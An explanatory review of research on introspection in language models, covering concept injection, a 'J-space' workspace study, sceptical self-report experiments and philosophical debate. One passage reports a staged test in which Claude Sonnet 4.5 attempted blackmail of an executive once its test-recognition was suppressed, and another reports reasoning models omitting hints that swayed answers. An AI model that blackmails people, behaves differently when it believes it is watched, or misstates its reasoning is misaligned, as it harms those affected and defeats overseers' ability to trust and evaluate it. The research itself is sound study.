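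Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes from such experiments that current models have "some functional introspective awareness". This means that some models can, in some conditions, correctly answer questions about some of their internal states, though they usually fail. Lindsey does not claim that they have subjective experience or human-like self-awareness.

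### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to say so |
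| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, without going through text the model has already written | A model steered towards one topic notices its obsession after reading a few of its own sentences |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so | Researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love" |

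The last example is the least obvious failure. "I am thinking about" is a natural way to begin the answer whatever state the model is in, and the stimulated neurons then supply the next word. The model doesn't need to represent the fact that it is thinking about love before it produces that word. To meet the fourth criterion, it would need a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state.

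Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show such a representation directly. The indirect evidence comes from questions that an urge to say "love" would not help the model answer, such as whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. If the model answers yes only when researchers have altered its activations, it must have detected something about its state. It might have detected only that the state is unusual in this context.

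### How concept injection works

Concept injection is steering with a vector that stands for a known concept, followed by a question about the model's own state. For the concept "bread", the main version has five steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record the activation a(bread) at the last token before its reply.
2. Do the same with many other words, and subtract their average:

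v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

3. Start a new conversation. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, steer the model at one layer by adding v, multiplied by a chosen strength.

5. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answer. It counts as a success if the model says that it detects a thought, says so before mentioning the concept, names the concept correctly and writes coherently.

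Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and tried many layers and injection strengths. In Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. On control trials, the model got the same prompt without an injection.

| Models | False alarms on control trials | Injected concepts detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | None in 100 trials | About 20% |
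| Seven older Claude models | None in 100 trials | Less often |
| Versions trained to avoid refusals | Sometimes frequent | More often than false alarms in a few models |
| Models with no chat training | Fairly frequent | No more often than false alarms |

The two newest models did best, but among the others, performance did not closely follow general ability. Some older models seemed inclined to refuse the task, and did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. The models without chat training failed completely, so training after pretraining seems to matter a great deal.

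The 20 percent rate is for the best settings and means about ten successes across 50 concepts. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other kinds of words.

### Why an immediate "yes" matters

An injection changes the model's activations but not the text it has in front of it when it begins its answer. Without an injection, Opus 4.1 always said that it detected nothing. If it starts by saying that it does detect something, only the changed activations can explain the difference. If it had first written several sentences about bread, it could have worked out that it was thinking about bread by reading its own text, as any reader could.

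This shows that the activations affect the answer through an internal route. The model may still not have recognised anything, since the injected vector could simply make "yes" more likely. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect bread is one way to do that. In another version of the prompt, a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, so it could mention the vector's concept without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials. Later studies examined whether the model detects the concept itself or only a disturbance.

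A model can detect an injection without identifying it. When Lindsey injected vectors pointing in the opposite direction to the concept vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often, but the words it named followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made the words up. It may also have made up other details, such as its descriptions of how an injected thought feels.

In one failed trial, "ocean" was injected and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the text, but the model did not report it. In another, with the injection at a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, and then changed its answer. It may have inferred the injection from its own words, so this case fails the internality criterion. At high injection strengths, the concept dominated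 the output and the model stopped answering the question.

The explanation in the prompt also helps a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Telling a thought from text

Injecting the concept "bread" might make the model misread its prompt as containing that word. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept at its tokens. In separate trials, the model had to say what word it was thinking about or copy out the sentence.

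A judge matched the word each model gave for the injected concept to one of ten options, so guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. The model also had to copy the text exactly. All nine Claude models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could therefore access the injected concept without losing the text. Lindsey claims only that this proves the ability exists in one set-up, because the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

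This is weaker evidence of introspection than the detection experiment, because a model asked what word it is thinking about can succeed by saying whatever word the vector makes likely, as in the "love" example.

### Disowning a word

Developers can write the beginning of a chat model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually replied that the word was an accident.

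Lindsey then injected "bread" at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 called the prefilled word an accident much less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, did not have the same effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

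The wording of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking what it had intended to say. This is plausible because the concept vectors come from moments when a model is about to talk about the concept. But the injection might also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a reasonable response to it. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, but that does not rule out a change in its apparent topic.

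In Opus 4.1, this experiment worked best just over halfway through the network. The layer that worked best for detecting and naming concepts had no effect here, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

A report can be grounded, as the second criterion requires, and still be false. The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" depended on its internal state, but a researcher had written the word.

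### Thinking about aquariums

In the last experiment, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the copied sentence and the vector for "aquariums", and compared it with the similarity to the vectors for other words.

In all the models, the similarity was higher when the instruction was to think about the word. In most of them, it was also above the baseline when the instruction was not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Mentioning the word in positive or negative statements, such as "I often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none.

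Older models showed a larger difference between the two instructions. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still active in the final layer, where it could affect the output, while in Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer. This experiment tests control, and Lindsey accepts that control may not require introspective awareness.

All four experiments put models in situations unlike any in their training or normal use. Lindsey also warns that the mechanisms could be shallow and specialised, so success in these experiments does not mean that a model can explain its ordinary decisions.

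### The J-space

Anthropic's July 2026 research, described in full in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers evidence about which activations a model can report. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

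The researchers looked for something with the same functions in language models, but they take no position on whether it involves experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. Readers can easily miss this distinction between function and experience because the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

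The method starts from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons. The researchers calculated it for each layer from 1,000 texts, where t is the position of a small change and t′ is that position or a later one:

J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one vector per token. Adding the vector for "spider" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Averaging picks out a general tendency to say the word, rather than the word's role in one particular text.

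A model has more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors could be combined to rebuild almost any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, each with a positive weight:

activation = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + remainder

Here k is usually at most 25. The sum is the activation's J-space part, and the J-space is the set of all such sums. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary entry per token, fixed in advance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions could explain. It had meaningful content only in layers from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network.

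### What the model reports

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the J-space just before the model answered. When they replaced it with "Rugby", the model said that it had been thinking of rugby.

To find out whether other activity could have the same effect, they computed concept vectors much as Lindsey did and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They scaled the two parts to equal size and tried the swap with each, across many categories.

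| Vectors used for the swap | New item among the model's top five answers (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59 |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5 |

Equal scaling favours the J-space part, which is normally only about a quarter as long as the rest. But even the small effect of the rest came through the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space readings at their normal values.

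They also repeated the injection experiment, but added the vector only while the model read the question. They prefilled the answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. It named the injected concept in most trials. This result is not comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent, because in that experiment the model also had to detect the thought.

When nothing was injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", a word that was already active in the J-space while the model read the prompt. The answer was wrong, but it may still have reflected a real internal state. "Elephant" was also one of the two most common false alarms in a version of Opus 4 that Lindsey tested.

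The J-lens selects directions that make the model output particular words, so their link with reporting is partly built into the method. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that never appears in the model's output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", but swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

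### What the model can control

The J-space also responds to instructions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The target words almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore a concept activated it more than not mentioning it, but less than telling the model to think about it.

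The researchers report that similar instructions could not change the part of a representation outside the J-space. The control they did find was imperfect, because in some set-ups just mentioning a concept activated it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

Some J-space content seems to be about the model's own processing, which bears on the fourth criterion. Words such as "thinking" and "focused" appeared alongside "orange". In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about a concept, but the concept nearly always became active anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93 percent of trials and "damn" in 82 percent, but neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. These words might represent the model's failure to suppress the thought, or they might be a reaction to the instruction itself, which the researchers have not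 ruled out.

### States the model uses without reporting

If models report mainly from the J-space, much of their processing should be hard for them to describe. The researchers tested this with a Spanish passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made Sonnet 4.5 say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the network must have carried information about the language by another route.

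Researchers found a similar result for the character count that Claude uses to decide where to break lines. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model continued a passage, even though it broke the lines in roughly the right places. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and changing them changed the answer but not the line breaks. A model can therefore report a state accurately using a representation that it doesn't use in its ordinary behaviour.

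In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. They compare this with the limits of human introspection. People also invent explanations for processes they cannot observe.

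Reports of experience also depend on the J-space. When the researchers suppressed its most active contents, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of an imagined person's feelings did too, so suppression may affect emotional language in general. The result is not good evidence that the original descriptions were accurate.

### Criticism of the workspace claim

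In the same collection of commentaries, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single workspace. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. The J-lens could still pick them all out, because it selects directions that affect the output. They are also very uncertain whether models have experiences.

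The J-lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no suitable token may not appear at all. It lists active words but doesn't show how they relate to one another. The researchers acknowledge both limits and say they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda's commentary includes an attempt to repeat the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to think about a concept worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the attempt or because Qwen is a weaker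 model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related.

Nanda also questions an experiment on whether models recognise that they are being tested. In 71 percent of runs of a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", this fell to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The researchers take this as evidence that recognising the test had influenced the model's behaviour. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect, but points out that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, which can affect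 what it does next even if its underlying assessment has not changed.

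## The case that self-reports are inferred from public evidence

Sceptics argue that when a model describes itself, it infers a likely answer from evidence that anyone could use, such as the prompt, the text so far, and general knowledge of how people and language models behave. If so, self-reports will often be correct when a well-informed outsider could also guess the answer, but unreliable when only the model's internal states could supply it.

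### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Some psychologists hold a similar view of people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with shared beliefs about what usually causes such choices. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the participants may have used no information that the outsiders lacked.

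Language models do something similar. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features computed the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An outsider would guess the same method, because most written explanations of addition use carrying.

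Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. An omission is weaker evidence than a false explanation. As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), such studies test what a model mentions unprompted, and it might be able to report more if asked.

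### A model guesses its own temperature

Someone with a headache knows about it without needing outside evidence, while everyone else has to infer it from the person's face or words. Philosophers call this privileged access. A model has privileged access if it has information about its own state that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access.

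Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. Under this definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Their first example is a poem about elephants by Google's Gemini. When asked about its creative process, the model gave an account that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They reject this as introspection because the account most likely imitated how human writers describe their work.

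Their second example is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software then picks a token with probability

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens)

where T is the temperature. If one token scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature shaped the sentence and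 the sentence shaped the report. They offered the examples to illustrate the concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and says they had a fever, their report is accurate and their body caused it, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that gives the system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes.

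The first study tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model was asked to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence in no specified style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences that they or other models had written. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and no better than guessing at either.

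These results show that the models were judging the style of the text. They are less useful for testing privileged access, because a model that cannot do a task at all cannot show an advantage at it. Reports at chance accuracy would not count as introspection on the lightweight definition either. Temperature is also an unusual target, because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores. The activations contain no trace of it until the sampled words come back as input, so a failure to report it is little evidence about whether models can report states that the activations do contain.

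### Labels that the input gives away

Two other research groups asked models about their activations directly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, and used either a probe for unethical actions or PCA to choose a direction in its activations. They labelled each sentence 1 if its activation had a high value along that direction and 0 if it had a low one. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

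Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a reader could do this without seeing any activations. If the label mostly depends on whether an action is unethical, the examples show the pattern. To remove this clue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction along which every sentence had a definite value, but the values no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

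For the PCA directions, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer. These embeddings contain information about which words are in a sentence, but nothing the model has computed from those words. With the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The second group, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), studied conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims. One prompt said that George Auriol worked in London, although the model had learned that he worked in Paris. To measure how strongly the model held each answer, they copied its activations one at a time into a second prompt that asked the model to talk about whatever the activation represented. The strength of an answer was

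(number of activations that led the model to mention it) / (number of layers × number of generated tokens)

They sorted these strengths into three bands, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the band for new cases. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "London". The table shows how often each method chose the right band.

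| Test cases | Method | Llama 3 70B, known answer (%) | Llama 3 70B, claimed answer (%) | Gemma 3 27B, known answer (%) | Gemma 3 27B, claimed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Natural mix | Classifier, subject and claimed answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Natural mix | Classifier, known and claimed answer | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |
| Balanced | The model itself | 47 | 39 | 45 | 41 |
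| Balanced | Classifier, subject and claimed answer | 49 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| Balanced | Classifier, known and claimed answer | 50 | 54 | 52 | 48 |

In the balanced tests, where each band was equally common, guessing would score 33 percent. The classifiers could not even detect that the prompt contained a false claim. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how well known the names were, because models recall common facts more easily.

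The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the table does not compare them fairly. It does show that much of the information needed for the task is in the names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that injecting a vector for the claimed answer raised the strength the model predicted for that answer and lowered the strength it predicted for the known answer. This is better evidence that an internal state affects the report. But a model that estimates the strengths from the names would also change its estimates if someone altered its representation of the names.

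The test with shuffled labels may have been too hard. Shuffling the labels produces an arbitrary direction, which may not correspond to anything the model uses or has a word for. A person could have privileged access to a headache and still be unable to report the combined activity of a random set of neurons. Anthropic also found that models report mainly from the J-space, a small part of their activations, which is another reason to expect them to fail on arbitrary directions. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of these tests might still reveal privileged access.

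### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When they told a model to imitate sentences with a certain label, its activations moved in the corresponding direction. But a model that has seen kind actions labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 can move its activations just by writing about something kind.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this option. They based their design on experiments in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle's size depends on their brain activity, but nobody tells them how. Aoki and colleagues told a model to maximise a score while writing the same sentence on every turn. A probe for sentiment, ethics or truth read the model's activations on that sentence and gave a probability p for the positive label. The model then received one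 of three scores:

- 100p, rounded down, which rewards the positive label
- 100 minus that number, which rewards the negative label
- a random whole number from 0 to 100

An observer who sees only the conversation cannot tell what the score measures. A model that can control the relevant state should raise the probe's output under the first score and lower it under the second.

Aoki and colleagues ran 50 turns per session on four Llama and Qwen models, at five depths and with about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. In the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output rose under all three kinds of score, including the random one. Differences between the scores were statistically significant in some settings, but they were small and varied across models and datasets. They conclude that the models did not reliably control states to which they would need privileged access.

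The task requires learning as well as access, so a model could fail because it never discovers what raises the score. The models had little chance to experiment, because they always chose the most likely token and had to write the same words every turn. Their activations could vary between turns only because the conversation had grown. The probes also averaged only 73 percent accuracy.

In Anthropic's experiments with aquariums and citrus fruits, Claude models showed more control over their internal states while writing fixed text. But the prompt named the concept, so an observer could have predicted what would change. The results show that a model can follow an instruction about its internal state, which does not require it to detect that state.

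### Models that predict themselves

The best replies to the sceptics come from experiments that compare a model's self-knowledge with what an outsider can learn about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. Typically, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They then checked the answer by running the model on the original prompt.

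At first, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. The researchers trained each one on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, without letting it write out any reasoning. They also trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first. If self-prediction depended only on patterns in the training examples, the second model should have done equally well. On new datasets, it did much worse:

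| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more training did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where the old and new behaviours differed, GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

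The advantage had limits. Models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was 74.5 percent accurate at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question like "Are you sure?" would sway it, while GPT-4o was 76.5 percent accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. The training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

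Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use self-simulation. To predict the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", a model could begin to compute the answer, get "Fuji", and read off the "u". This would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, and why long answers were too hard to predict, since a model cannot compute a whole story before writing its first word. Self-simulation uses internal information, but it only requires the model to answer the original question silently and then answer a question about the result.

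Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends on what we let the outsider do. A second model that sees only text cannot run the first one, but a researcher can run it on the original prompt and get a more reliable answer with about the same amount of computation. On a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition, self-simulation would then not count, although they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access.

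### Questions about grammar

A model might also predict itself best just because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with models that were nearly identical. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, a model's internal preference is

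log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If model A introspects, its answers should match its own internal preferences better than they match those of a near-copy, such as the same architecture trained from a different random start.

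They found that 21 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, had no special advantage in predicting themselves. The models chose the right sentence well above chance by both methods, but the correlation between their answers and any model's internal preferences never exceeded 0.25. More similar models predicted each other better, and the researchers found no advantage for self-prediction once they allowed for this similarity. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for all the models to agree on.

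This is a good control for similarity, and Binder and colleagues did not have one, but the two results are compatible. The questions here were about English, not about the model. A model that can tell which sentence is better English has no reason to use its own probabilities, which also depend on things like how common the words are. The models also had no training in predicting their own behavior, and Binder's models did poorly without it.

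### Assigned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report how they make decisions. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

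score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where w is a weight and a is the option's value for that attribute. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker but never showed them the weights. New choices by the trained models revealed the weights they were actually using, which had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked how heavily the models would weigh each attribute.

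| Model | GPT-4o: correlation of reported with actual weights | GPT-4o mini: correlation of reported with actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the trained models used. These reports were almost useless, so common sense about what buyers like cannot explain the results in the second row. The models also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.8.

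Further training also helped models report weights they already had. For choices they had not been trained on, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because those weights were not random. The assumption that most people prefer cheaper cereal, for example, may lead a model both to choose cheaper cereal and to report that it does.

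Even the results with random weights do not show that the models observe themselves deciding. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe them. A model that learns from many examples that Macbeth picks high ceilings could store this as a fact about Macbeth and recall it the way it recalls a fact about Paris. The report would be accurate without drawing on any process active at the time. Singh and colleagues add that an outsider can also work out the weights by asking the model to make enough choices, as the researchers did.

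### Trained habits

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models in broader habits, such as taking financial risks or writing insecure code. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it, but the models could describe it afterwards. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might report that its code was insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the mechanism. They repeated the training on open models while changing as little as possible, with an adapter that adds

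(a · x) b

to the output of one layer. Here x is the layer's input, and a and b are learned vectors, so the adapter can push activations only along the direction b. This was enough for the risk-taking model to describe itself correctly every time and the insecure-code model 85 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the adapter and steered the original models with a single fixed vector. One type of vector, trained only to make the model produce the desired responses from the training set, gave correct self-descriptions 100 and 87 percent of the time.

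So a single vector can change both what a model does and what it says about itself. The simplest explanation is that the vector makes the idea of risk more active, so the model picks the risky option and also answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. As in Lindsey's "love" example, it does not need to observe its own choices. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest another possibility, that the original training data already linked unsafe code to statements about writing unsafe code.

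Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that neither did much to produce the self-description associated with the other. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. This does not follow, because a model with one general ability to detect its habits would still need different states to represent different habits. A vector for risk-taking should therefore not make such a model report that it writes insecure code.

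### States about other states

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires more than privileged access. Every computation in a language model uses its activations. When a model classifies a review as positive, its answer depends on an internal state, but nobody concludes that it has introspected. They also require a second-order representation, such as a state that means "my answer was a guess". Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspective awareness is similar.

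Accurate reports cannot show that a model meets this requirement. Suppose that tampering makes an activation unusually large, and a simple rule makes the model say "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold. The reports could be very reliable without the rule representing the activation as an activation, just as a metal strip bends with heat without representing the temperature. Singh and colleagues compare the difference to that between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

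They suggest three kinds of evidence for a second-order representation, none of them conclusive:

- The state responds to the full range of conditions it supposedly represents. A state meaning "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Later processing uses the state as information about the model, for example to express doubt or change course.
- The state follows the condition and not just a cue that usually comes with it. In the tampering example, researchers could produce large activations without tampering, and tamper without making activations larger.

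Some philosophers would find the demand for a special inner monitor too strong, because they doubt that people have one. Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about our own minds largely by interpreting ourselves, as we interpret others. Alex Byrne holds that people find out whether they believe it will rain by thinking about the weather. Comșa and Shanahan's definition follows Carruthers's tradition, but they take no position on how human introspection works. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily qualify as introspective on such accounts, and criticize the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states.

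Requiring a second-order representation may also be too strict for practical purposes. If a simple threshold reliably revealed tampering that outsiders could not detect as easily, developers would want to use it whether or not it represented anything. Song and colleagues define introspection by its advantage over outside observation for a similar reason. A second-order representation matters more if we want to predict whether reports will stay accurate in new situations, because a rule that relies on one cue fails when that cue changes.

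Others require more than monitoring. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects to the lightweight account because many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. Requiring only second-order representation raises the same problem. A program that logs its own memory use has a description of its internal state and can act on it, but few people would say it introspects.

Zakharova argues that introspection also needs a subject that persists over time, and doubts that current models have one. Each reply in a conversation is processed separately, and different replies may run on different machines. Comșa and Shanahan try to limit this problem by asking the model for the text and the report in a single response, but Zakharova thinks a model would need something like a person's psychological continuity.

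Zakharova also requires that a system cannot be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. Someone who feels pain cannot wonder whose pain it is, in the way they might wonder whose bandaged hand they see in a mirror. The temperature test fails this requirement because a model that judges a sentence by its style could judge another model's sentence the same way. The objection has less force against reports that depend on the model's activations rather than on the text it has read. Even then, a model could detect an unusual state and wrongly attribute it to something in the prompt.

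## What a model detects when a concept is injected

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text of the conversation gives no sign of it. The remaining dispute is over what the model responds to when it says it detects a thought, and there are four main hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What the injection does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
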